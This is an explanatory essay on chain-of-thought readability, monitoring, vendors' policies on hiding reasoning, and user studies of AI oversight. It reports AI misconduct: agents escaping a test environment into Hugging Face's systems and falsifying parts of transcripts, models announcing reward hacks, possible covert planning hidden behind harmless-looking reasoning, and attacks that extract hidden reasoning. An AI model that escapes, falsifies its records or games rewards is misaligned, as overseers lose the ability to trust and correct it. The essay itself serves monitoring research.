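# Will demand for human-readable AI reasoning last as users grow used to AI?

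## What readable AI reasoning is and who can read it

Reasoning models are AI systems that write out their working before they answer. Given a hard question, such a model breaks the problem down, tries approaches and corrects mistakes in this text, which researchers call the chain of thought (CoT). The text is mostly in English or another human language, so people can largely read it. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* says it can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which are the words and fragments of words that a language model processes.

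Few people in the field expected AI reasoning to be readable. Safety researcher Tomek Korbak recalled in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that ten years earlier, researchers expected AI agents to reason in long lists of numbers. People could have watched what these agents did but not seen their goals or plans. The readability of AI reasoning today has to do with how current models compute and how developers train them.

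### Why models write before they answer

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each token it runs one forward pass, in which it converts all the text so far into numbers, sends these through a fixed stack of layers, and uses the final layer's output to pick the next token. It then adds the token to the text and starts the next pass.

Almost all leading models use a design called the transformer. In one pass, a transformer can do an enormous amount of arithmetic in parallel but only a limited amount in sequence, because the numbers move up through its layers and never back down. This limit hardly matters when adding a thousand numbers, since a machine can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish after ten rounds. But parallel arithmetic helps little with repeated squaring, because each square is the input for the next. A model gets past the limit by writing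 intermediate results into the text, which the next pass takes in at the bottom layer and can build on. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the chain of thought as working memory.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that without a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems that very shallow circuits, or networks of simple logical operations, can solve. If it first writes T steps, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T operations can solve. In the paper's experiments, writing out steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as repeated squaring, especially in models with few layers.

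In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated upper bounds on the opaque serial depth of Google's Gemma 3 models. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of dependent computing steps a model can take without writing anything readable. The upper bound was 4,490 steps for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. A step can be as small as one addition, and every layer uses many steps. The count restarts each time the model writes a token.

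### Why the writing is in human language

A working memory doesn't have to be readable. A model could in principle use the word "table" to mean "carry the seven" and calculate just as well. Models mostly don't do this because of pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a vast collection of human writing. For that task, a token is useful only in the sense that people give it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the resulting habit a "natural language prior".

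In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts many problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring answers. Usually the score depends only on the final answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek described an almost pure case of this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It rewarded its model R1-Zero for correct answers and for placing the reasoning between the right markers, regardless of the reasoning's content. Accuracy on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the chains of thought grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. They were also hard to read, with English and Chinese mixed in a single text. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language and accepted a slight loss of performance.

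Readability thus comes from pretraining, and reinforcement learning at best preserves it. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, call a model's outputs "natural-language-rooted" if they began as imitations of human material, still consist of the same tokens, and still function for the model as text rather than as a code for something else. Outputs can meet all these conditions and still become illegible after enough reinforcement learning.

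Leaving the reasoning ungraded has an advantage, however. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that if training never penalizes what a model writes in its chain of thought, it gives the model no incentive to leave anything out. Developers do sometimes grade the reasoning. DeepSeek's safety reward for R1 scored the whole response, including the reasoning, and OpenAI accidentally graded chains of thought while training some of its models. OpenAI concluded that its accidental grading had probably done little harm to monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence for this largely, but not entirely, reassuring.

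### Three texts and three readers

A reader may see any of three texts. The raw reasoning is the chain of thought exactly as the model produced it. The reasoning summary is a shortened rewrite of the raw reasoning. The final answer is the model's result.

Customers of OpenAI's hosted models pay for the raw reasoning but can see only a summary, which they have to request. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a model is asked for the capital of France. Its answer is six words long, while the summary of its reasoning runs to a paragraph and considers whether to mention the city's history and art. Raw reasoning is easier to see with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks services that run its open-weight models to return the raw text by default.

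Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that summarising an AI's reasoning can remove hesitations, dead ends and self-corrections, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not measure these effects.

Different readers see different amounts of the reasoning. Users of OpenAI's hosted models see the final answer and at most a summary of the reasoning. Developers have the raw reasoning, but there is too much for any staff to read, so they run automated monitors, often language models themselves, that read the chain of thought and flag suspicious cases. The developer can then block the response, replace it or have a person look at it. Outside investigators and auditors see what the developer gives them.

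An incident in July 2026 shows how important the raw text can be. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and the contents of a message board, but could not question the main model involved. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Nobody read the agents' reasoning in time, but OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

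### Legible, faithful and monitorable

A text is legible if a given reader can follow it. It is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. It is monitorable if a reader or an automated monitor can use it to predict properties of the model's behaviour, such as misconduct. These properties often occur together, but none guarantees another.

Suppose a multiple-choice physics question comes with a note that a professor favours answer C. The model picks C because of the note, but its chain of thought derives C from the laws of motion and doesn't mention the note. This reasoning is readable but unfaithful, because it omits the model's actual reason for choosing C. Such cases are difficult to rule out because nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to measure faithfulness directly, as Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure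 Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*.

A monitor can also misjudge reasoning that is easy to read. Li and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-14B look for security flaws in computer code. In one case it wrote that an end-of-text character in the middle of a string would make the program reserve too little memory before copying the string. The analysis reads well but is wrong, because the function that measures the string and the function that copies it both stop at that character. A jury of three OpenAI models unanimously accepted the analysis, even though they had the code and a reference answer, but it failed two human reviews. Over 59 such analyses, the jury agreed with the human label 42% of the time. Always giving the most common label would have matched 53% of the time. The jury had to find technical errors, which is probably harder than spotting an openly stated intention to cheat, so the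 result does not show that monitors are unreliable in general.

Conversely, a monitor may be able to read reasoning that a user can't. For example, a multilingual monitor may easily read reasoning in Chinese that is unreadable to a user who reads only English.

A simple calculation illustrates the alternatives to plain language. A school buys 18 notebooks at 4 euros each, gets a quarter off their price and pays 6 euros for delivery. The table shows three ways a model could arrive at the total of 60 euros. Its last two columns apply the criteria of Emmons and colleagues, who rate legibility separately from coverage. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same answer.

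| Way of working | Text before the answer | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | Eighteen notebooks at 4 euros cost 72 euros. A quarter off leaves 54. Delivery adds 6, which makes 60. | High | Full |
| Private shorthand | vb72 ~k54 oth60 | Low | Full |
| No text | None | Nothing to rate | None |

A patient reader who has the question can decode this shorthand from the numbers. Ten thousand tokens of it about unfamiliar software would be much harder to follow. In the row without text, the model has to get from 18 notebooks to 60 euros entirely in its internal numbers. This is called latent reasoning, or informally "neuralese". Some of it happens in every forward pass, but certain designs would allow far more, for instance by feeding the model's internal state back in place of a written token. A milder variant may already be in use. *What's neuralese and why is everyone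 so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) discusses a press report, based on an anonymous source, that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, which means that the input passes through some layers several times before the next token. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023.

### The 2025 position paper

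A current model can easily do the sum about the notebooks without writing anything down. If it writes full sentences anyway, they may play no part in how it reaches the answer. Korbak and colleagues built their 2025 position paper around this difference between having to write and merely tending to write. Its authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and several smaller organisations, so it reflects unusually broad agreement among competitors.

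On sufficiently hard tasks, they argue, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes there. The most serious harms they consider, such as a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require long planning, so the model would have to write down at least some of its plan. They acknowledge that the incriminating part might not show, because the model might do that reasoning within its forward passes while writing text that looks harmless. Some dangerous actions also need little reasoning.

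On easier tasks, monitoring depends on models' habit of writing their reasoning down. Models caught exploiting flaws in their training have often announced it in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack", although it is unclear how often they needed to write this down. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, offers some evidence that this habit is strong, because models were poor at following instructions about the form and content of their own reasoning. Korbak adds in his talk that critics overstate unfaithfulness because they test models mainly on tasks that do not require a chain of thought. This is a fair point about hard tasks, but innocent-looking reasoning on easy tasks still proves very little.

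Either condition can lapse. Models need to write less as they manage more within a single pass, and latent reasoning could remove the need. Their language can drift away from ordinary English if developers greatly expand training that rewards only answers. Models can also become less inclined to write their reasoning down if training penalises long reasoning or rewards reasoning that looks good, or if they pick up signs that someone is monitoring them. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale.

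The position paper leaves open whether developers should show raw reasoning to users. Users who see it could notice and report problems. But a company that displays the reasoning is legally and publicly accountable for it, and may be tempted to train the model until its reasoning looks safe, which would make the reasoning less useful as evidence. Reasoning that pleases users therefore does not always serve monitors, which complicates any plan to rely on user demand to protect readability.

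Will users still want readable reasoning as they grow used to AI, or will the demand fade, as it did for touchscreen apps that imitated paper and leather? If users stop asking for it, what would keep the reasoning readable for the developers and investigators who still need it?

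## Establish who asks for readable reasoning, and for what

AI companies have repeatedly changed what users can see of their models' reasoning. Users' reactions to these changes are the best available evidence of who wants to read that reasoning.

### What companies have shown since 2024

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and hid the raw reasoning from users. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that the company weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. OpenAI hoped one day to search the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating its user. To keep the reasoning useful for this, it ruled out training the model to follow company policy or please users there, and it did not want users to see reasoning without such training. Users instead got a model-written summary, and OpenAI taught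 o1 to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer.

Some developers objected at once. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison wrote that he was "not at all happy" with the policy. He took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies from training their models on its reasoning.

OpenAI researcher Noam Brown recalled that when he briefed people on o1 before its release, seeing the reasoning live was usually what convinced them that the model was important. His post appears in Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025).

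In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which showed users its full reasoning. TechCrunch's *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model’s thought process* (2025) says this helped users see when the model was on the right or wrong track, while OpenAI's summaries had sometimes been wrong. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says OpenAI's earlier summaries also made it hard for developers to follow the model's logic and adjust their prompts. On 6 February, less than three weeks after R1 came out, OpenAI began to show a fuller account of o3-mini's reasoning, though it still withheld the raw text.

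Google moved the other way in May 2025, when it replaced its Gemini models' raw reasoning with summaries in AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* counts the display of raw reasoning among the key advantages of Gemini 2.5 Pro over OpenAI's o1 and o3. A complaint on Google's developer forum, *Massive Regression*, gathered 107 likes and many replies. One customer, who had used the reasoning to check that Gemini followed his standing instructions, cancelled his subscription. Another now preferred DeepSeek R1.

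Google's Logan Kilpatrick wrote in the *Massive Regression* thread that only a very small percentage of people read the reasoning in the Gemini app, Google's consumer product, and that he thought summaries were better for app users. He accepted that developers needed the raw text and offered to explore bringing it back to AI Studio. He could also imagine the raw text becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models did more of their work while reasoning. A product manager later asked developers in the same thread to help Google get the summaries right rather than restore the raw text.

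The protest shows that some people depended on the raw text, but it is weak evidence of how many, since a forum thread attracts people who object. Kilpatrick gave no figure either, and Google had a stake in the answer. Still, both accounts are consistent with a small group that wanted the text badly and a large public that rarely opened it.

Anthropic changed its policy more gradually. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, returned its full reasoning. The Claude 4 models, released that May, returned a summary instead. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* gives "preventing misuse" as the reason for summarizing. Starting with Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic has included the summary only if the developer asks for it.

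### What companies show at the end of 2026

Most software built on these models uses an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's program send requests to a model and receive answers. The API's default settings determine what the program receives unless the developer changes them. The table lists these defaults for each company's hosted models and for open-weight models. The Google entry describes Gemini 3 as of June 2026, before Gemini 4.

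| Models | Reasoning returned by default | Available on request | Raw text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hosted | None | Summary | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 5 and later | None | Summary or short progress notes | No |
| Google, Gemini 3 | None | Summary | No |
| Open-weight models | Usually the full text | – | Yes |

Anthropic and Google, like OpenAI, charge for the full reasoning. OpenAI may also require an organisation to verify its identity before it can get summaries. Developers with access complained in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* that OpenAI's o3 model often left the summaries out. OpenAI staff confirmed that this was expected for some requests, particularly those that let the model use tools.

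Anthropic's *Thinking* recommends omitting the reasoning summary when an application does not display it, because the answer then starts to appear sooner. Omitting it does not change the price. This suggests that many applications have no use for the summary, although a company worried about copying would choose the same default. Anthropic is also testing a display that returns only the brief notes some models write between actions, such as a note that they have found a bug and are about to fix it. A developer who instead asks the model to include its reasoning in its answer may receive a refusal.

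The programmer Armin Ronacher observes in *What Is Reasoning* (2026) that the raw reasoning of open-weight models can be long and confusing. He considers this a good reason to keep it separate from what users normally see. OpenAI tells companies that build on its open-weight models not to show end users the raw text at all, because it may contain harmful material or reveal the companies' instructions to the model.

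### Why companies withhold the raw text

Developers can train a "student" model on another model's output, a technique called distillation. Raw reasoning is especially valuable for this. In the school notebooks example, the answer "60 euros" gives the student model one number to imitate. The reasoning also shows it which operations to perform and in what order and, on a hard problem, how to notice a mistake and recover.

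O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks. Students that learned from a model's exact reasoning outperformed those that learned from high-level summaries. In *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), OpenAI presents copying a model this way as a safety problem because it can pass on skills that are useful for cyberattacks. Before making this security argument, OpenAI had cited competitive advantage in 2024 as a reason to withhold reasoning.

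Rivals do try to obtain models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that had begun by early July 2026. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models to make the models reproduce their hidden reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption.

Such tricks are possible because a model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. OpenAI and Anthropic can give the customer an encrypted copy of that reasoning, which the customer's program sends back with the next request. The model can use the contents, so an attacker can try to get it to repeat them. O'Shei notes that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. One of the new defences discards the reasoning if anyone has edited an earlier message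 in the conversation.

Restrictions on reusing reasoning also inconvenience honest customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that reasoning from these models works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. By default, a program that edits earlier messages and then sends the reasoning back gets an error. If a conversation moves to an older model, that model has to continue without the reasoning, which can make its next turn slower and more expensive.

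Some customers in the *Massive Regression* thread proposed compromises. One suggested restricting raw reasoning to accounts with active billing, and another suggested removing it only from the API, where a rival could collect it in bulk. Better summaries are a less promising compromise, because a summary that preserves more of how the model worked is more useful both to a developer looking for a fault and for training a rival's model.

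Distillation gives companies a reason to hide the reasoning text but not to make it unreadable, because encryption works equally well on plain English and gibberish.

### What each reader needs

The people who ask for readable reasoning want different things from it, and a summary serves some of them much better than others.

| Reader | Purpose | Does a summary suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Reassurance that the model is working and has understood the request | Usually |
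| Experienced users | Steering the model, learning from it | In part |
| Developers | Finding out why a prompt or program fails | For simple faults |
| Businesses | Reconstructing why an AI agent acted as it did | Not for a serious audit |
| Safety teams | Detecting misconduct | No |

A user who wants reassurance needs little more than a sign of progress and a hint of how the model understood the request. Anthropic's progress notes may reassure users better than the reasoning itself because they are short.

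Users need more detail to steer a model. Several people in the *Massive Regression* thread had used the raw reasoning to catch a misunderstanding early and correct their request. Some valued its candour. Gemini's reasoning might include a remark that the user was wrong, then a decision to stay polite, so the answer avoided the problem. The summaries omitted such remarks. Others read the reasoning to learn, and one programmer said it had helped him understand his own code. A good summary could meet much of this need, but it would have to include any disagreement with the user.

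Developers read the reasoning to find where a model went wrong. Google's *Gemini thinking* still advises them to study the reasoning summaries when they get an unexpected result. This works if the model misread the whole task, but if it misread one condition halfway through thousands of tokens, the summary may well omit the mistake. Google's staff conceded in *Massive Regression* that their summaries lacked the depth needed to debug prompts and check the model's assumptions.

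Businesses increasingly let AI agents act on their behalf, and may later have to explain what an agent did. They can establish much of this without the agent's reasoning, because their own software carries out most of the agent's actions and can log them. But a log of actions doesn't include the agent's reasons. O'Shei argues that paying customers need the reasoning to trace complex automated work, and that it is often the first sign of an agent going wrong. If so, businesses want to read the reasoning while the agent is running as well as in later audits.

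Some developers refuse to use models that hide their reasoning. In a Hacker News discussion that 0o_MrPatrick_o0 joined in June 2026, one explained that he feared that a web page could plant secret instructions in the model's reasoning and that the summary of that reasoning would not mention them. Others replied that a customer would still see the agent's actions. This is true of actions that run on the customer's computer, but some, such as web searches, run on the provider's servers. Other participants accepted hidden reasoning as a trade-off for protection against copying.

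Customers also want to check their bills. A summary cannot help with this. The raw text would let them count.

Reasoning summaries are least useful to safety teams. The model that writes OpenAI's summaries also blocks harmful content, so it may remove the passages that would reveal misconduct. For the GPT-6 Astra system card, which reports the model's safety tests, OpenAI used the raw reasoning to measure how often the model thought about how it would be graded or monitored. A model may write such thoughts in its reasoning but leave them out of its answer.

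### Whether user demand kept the reasoning readable

OpenAI has hidden raw reasoning since 2024, and Google and Anthropic have hidden theirs since 2025. If user demand had been the main reason the reasoning was readable, it should have become less readable once users could no longer see it.

AI reasoning has mostly stayed readable, even when customers don't see it. In September 2026, Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) still described existing frontier models as writing down their ideas in English. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could work from the agents' written reasoning, which no customer had seen. Pretraining on human text and OpenAI's early decision to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring explain this better than user demand does.

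Outsiders see too little hidden reasoning to be sure how readable all of it is. In the discussion that 0o_MrPatrick_o0 joined, one participant posted a passage that Anthropic's Mythos had written while playing solitaire. It was mostly card symbols, arrows and capitalized words joined by hyphens. Another participant quoted garbled reasoning from DeepSeek R1 that still led to the right answer in chemistry. These are isolated examples, but DeepSeek's users could see R1's reasoning, so showing reasoning to users does not guarantee that it stays readable.

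GPT-6 Astra is a more serious exception. OpenAI told Axios (*AI models are becoming unknowable*) that the model wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that this was unintentional. Safety researchers raised the alarm, and *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI's own chief scientist has warned against a race toward AI that can't be monitored. Users could not have noticed the change in the raw reasoning, because they had no access to it.

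The model that summarises reasoning for users may understand text that a person couldn't, so a fluent summary doesn't prove that the original is readable. Users' demand for readable summaries may therefore not protect the readability of the original, even indirectly.

Still, customers influence what companies invest in, even when they do not see the result. OpenAI improved its display of reasoning within weeks of the success of DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek, which showed users R1's reasoning, gave up a little performance to keep that reasoning in one language. So far, companies have had to give up little for readability, because it came with pretraining. If a less readable design became much cheaper or more capable, companies whose business customers insisted on traceable agents would have more reason than others to resist it.

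The reply is right that demand could matter more in future than it has so far. But at OpenAI and Google, it has led to fuller summaries or promises of better ones, while the raw text stayed hidden. More pressure for an attractive display could even tempt a company to train the reasoning to look good. Customers also have trouble rewarding readable reasoning, because a business choosing between two hosted models can compare their summaries but cannot tell which model's underlying reasoning is readable.

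## Find out how experience changes what users read and check

Google's Logan Kilpatrick wrote in 2025 that few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app. His remark leaves open whether the rest never read it or read it at first and then stopped. Finding out would require following the same users for months and recording how often they open the reasoning. The public evidence is less direct, consisting of experiments in which people read reasoning on a single occasion and data on how programmers supervise coding agents as they gain experience.

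### What people get out of reading the reasoning

Raw reasoning is hard to read even for people who want to. In *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), nine experienced users of reasoning models read a chain of thought that contained errors and had to find the faulty steps and work out what had gone wrong. Many found the text too long, repetitive and badly organised, and four could not trace its conclusions back to their premises. Eight of the nine reviewed such reasoning sometimes or often, but the researchers had recruited people who knew these models well, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary users do.

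In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had models split their reasoning into self-contained steps, so that a reader could check or correct one step without keeping the rest in mind. Participants rated this format more useful and easier to use than an ordinary chain of thought, and the models solved mathematics problems about as well. So some people may skip the reasoning because of its format rather than a lack of interest. But readers who feel better able to check reasoning don't necessarily check it better. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which an interface for finding errors in AI agents' action records improved participants' confidence more than their accuracy.

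In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether reasoning helps people judge answers they cannot check themselves. They gave high-school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Each participant saw the answers in one of five formats, with 25 people per format, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The acceptance rates given below for wrong answers are derived from the study's other figures.

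| Shown with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Answer and raw reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Answer and reasoning summary | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that raw reasoning persuades people without informing them. Their figures are slightly more favorable, because people who saw raw reasoning accepted many more of the right answers and hardly more of the wrong ones. However, it did not help them reject wrong answers, and only the arguments for and against clearly helped with that. The groups were small, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Participants also rated the raw reasoning and its summary as the least helpful formats for understanding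 how the model reached its answer.

Visible reasoning can do harm when the reader knows something the model doesn't. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an experiment in which 752 people predicted which job candidates a company had hired. Participants made an initial choice, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final choice. Halfway through, they began to receive a rating of each candidate's personality, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. In this second half, participants who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for those who saw a short version of the reasoning and 81.7% for those who saw a long one. The personality ratings raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, but only by 16.2 points with the short version and 15.0 with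 the long one.

Readers are also bad at noticing what a text leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants one AI judgement on a moral question, along with its reasoning. In most cases, the researchers had inserted an error into the reasoning. Participants flagged 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of omissions. They also flagged an error in 15.5% of the texts that had none. A confident tone made them less likely to spot errors but did not change how much they trusted the system. Missing omissions matters because unfaithful reasoning often leaves something out, as when a model doesn't mention the professor's note that decided its answer.

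Some of the appeal of visible reasoning has little to do with its content. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people discuss personal problems with a chatbot. Before each suggestion, some participants saw five seconds of "thinking", which was a short statement of the chatbot's good intentions. The prompt for the suggestions was the same in every group. Compared with no display, statements that stressed expertise raised the average score for understanding and trust from 62 to 72 out of 100. Some participants took the pause as a sign of care, while others found it irritating. Longer thinking is also not a reliable sign of better judgement. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models for six common decision biases and found no reliable decline in bias as they reasoned for longer.

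Cox and colleagues also asked whether participants would want to talk to the chatbot again about such a problem. Their answers are the closest measure of demand in these experiments, and the display made no statistically significant difference to them.

These experiments suggest that showing an AI's reasoning reassures users more reliably than it helps them find mistakes. If so, demand from ordinary users is likely to weaken with experience, because people who already trust a product need less reassurance. None of the experiments ran long enough to test this.

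### How supervision changes with experience

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. When a machine takes over routine work, people have to supervise it, but they lose the practice they need to step in when it fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recounts later studies that showed people monitor automation less closely when it is reliable.

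The best data on AI come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's behalf. By default, it originally asked permission before each action, but users could turn on automatic approval for everything. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while people with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

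Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.) Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic acknowledges that part of this pattern may come from the product, because new users started with manual approval and some were bound to switch it off once they found the setting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Comparing new users with old ones is also difficult because people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, and they may have been more trusting from the start.

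Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test for it, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

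Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to stress how badly people review. The testers also worked in a test environment, with no project of their own at risk. Since August 2026 the automated check has been the default on most individual and team plans, so later approval rates will reflect Anthropic's choice of default as well as users' habits.

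In surveys of programmers, by contrast, those with more programming experience are more likely to read AI-written code closely. Of the 116 respondents in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25% read every line of AI-written code thoroughly before running it. The share was between 10% and 13% among those with up to seven years of programming experience, 50% among those with eight to fifteen years, and 53% among those with more. Almost all respondents had at some point accepted AI code that turned out to contain a subtle bug.

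This survey measured years of programming, whereas Anthropic measured sessions with an AI agent. People with more practice using an agent seem to supervise it more loosely, while those who know the subject better seem to read more closely. Years of programming could also reflect something other than knowledge, such as seniority or responsibility for the result.

Even careful programmers may not be able to keep reading all the code that AI agents write. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers who work with coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Many had found other ways to review code, with 63% comparing the result with the requirements, 56% inspecting the changes and 53% trying to understand the approach behind them. Half required additional human review for high-risk changes.

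### Whether users stop caring or become selective

The rise in automatic approval may mean that users stop caring what the agent does, or that they stop checking every step and save their attention for moments when something looks wrong. Approval rates would rise in both cases, so they cannot show which explanation is correct.

Interruptions are more informative. Users interrupt more often as they gain experience, which they would be unlikely to do if they had stopped caring. But the increase overstates their vigilance. People who approve each action can object at the prompt instead of interrupting, so some of the increase may only reflect a change in where users object.

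Better evidence for selective attention comes from the plans that Claude Code sometimes presents before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of permission requests. They may often reject a plan because they have thought of something better rather than because they found a mistake, but they are still engaging with it. A plan describes in plain language what the agent is about to do, while changing course is still easy. A permission request may show only a command, and the user may have already seen dozens of requests that afternoon.

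Most testers clicked through the prompts for dangerous commands, which suggests they weren't checking selectively, since a selective checker should have stopped there. The decline in their checking over a session may be due more to fatigue over hours than to habits formed over months, but fatigue also affects real users.

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues separates the two explanations most directly because it included both flagged and unflagged errors. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the visible checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code was wrong but passed the checks, so participants could find the defect only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or running their own tests. The instructions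 warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they found and fixed the silent defects in only 28 of 71 tasks. When they missed a defect, they were usually highly confident that their solution met all the requirements. Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

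A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that. One regular AI user described the same habit in an interview before the experiment, saying she did not go through much of an agent's work "unless it is not working".

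On balance, users seem to become selective about what they check with experience, rather than indifferent. But they check when they see signs of trouble, and many serious errors show none. If demand for readable reasoning follows the same pattern, it will surge after a failure and fall again once things go well.

That remains an inference, because none of these measures directly tracks demand for readable reasoning. A user can judge a command without reading the reasoning behind it. A programmer who reads every line is checking the code and may not care how the agent arrived at it. People who interrupt the agent may be reacting to a changed file or a long wait. But someone who never opens the reasoning might still object if it disappeared.

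### A test for fading demand

A product team could measure demand more directly as the share of sessions in which users open the reasoning. It would follow the same users for a year and sort their sessions by stakes and by whether there was a visible error, such as a failed test or an action the user had to undo. The team should define high stakes in advance by what the agent can change, such as payments or customer records.

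The numbers below are invented for illustration. They assume the same mix of sessions in both months.

| Type of session | Sessions per 1,000 | Opened in month 1 | Opened in month 12 if demand fades | Opened in month 12 if demand becomes selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, no error | 850 | 38% | 10% | 4% |
| Low stakes, error | 100 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| High stakes, no error | 40 | 50% | 10% | 45% |
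| High stakes, error | 10 | 70% | 10% | 80% |
| All sessions | 1,000 | 40% | 10% | 10% |

In both scenarios the overall share falls from 40% to 10%, so a team that looked only at this figure might remove the display in either case. In the first scenario the team would have some reason to remove it, because users no longer open the reasoning even when an important task goes wrong. In the second, users have stopped reading the reasoning only when little is at stake, and removing the display would take it away from people who still rely on it.

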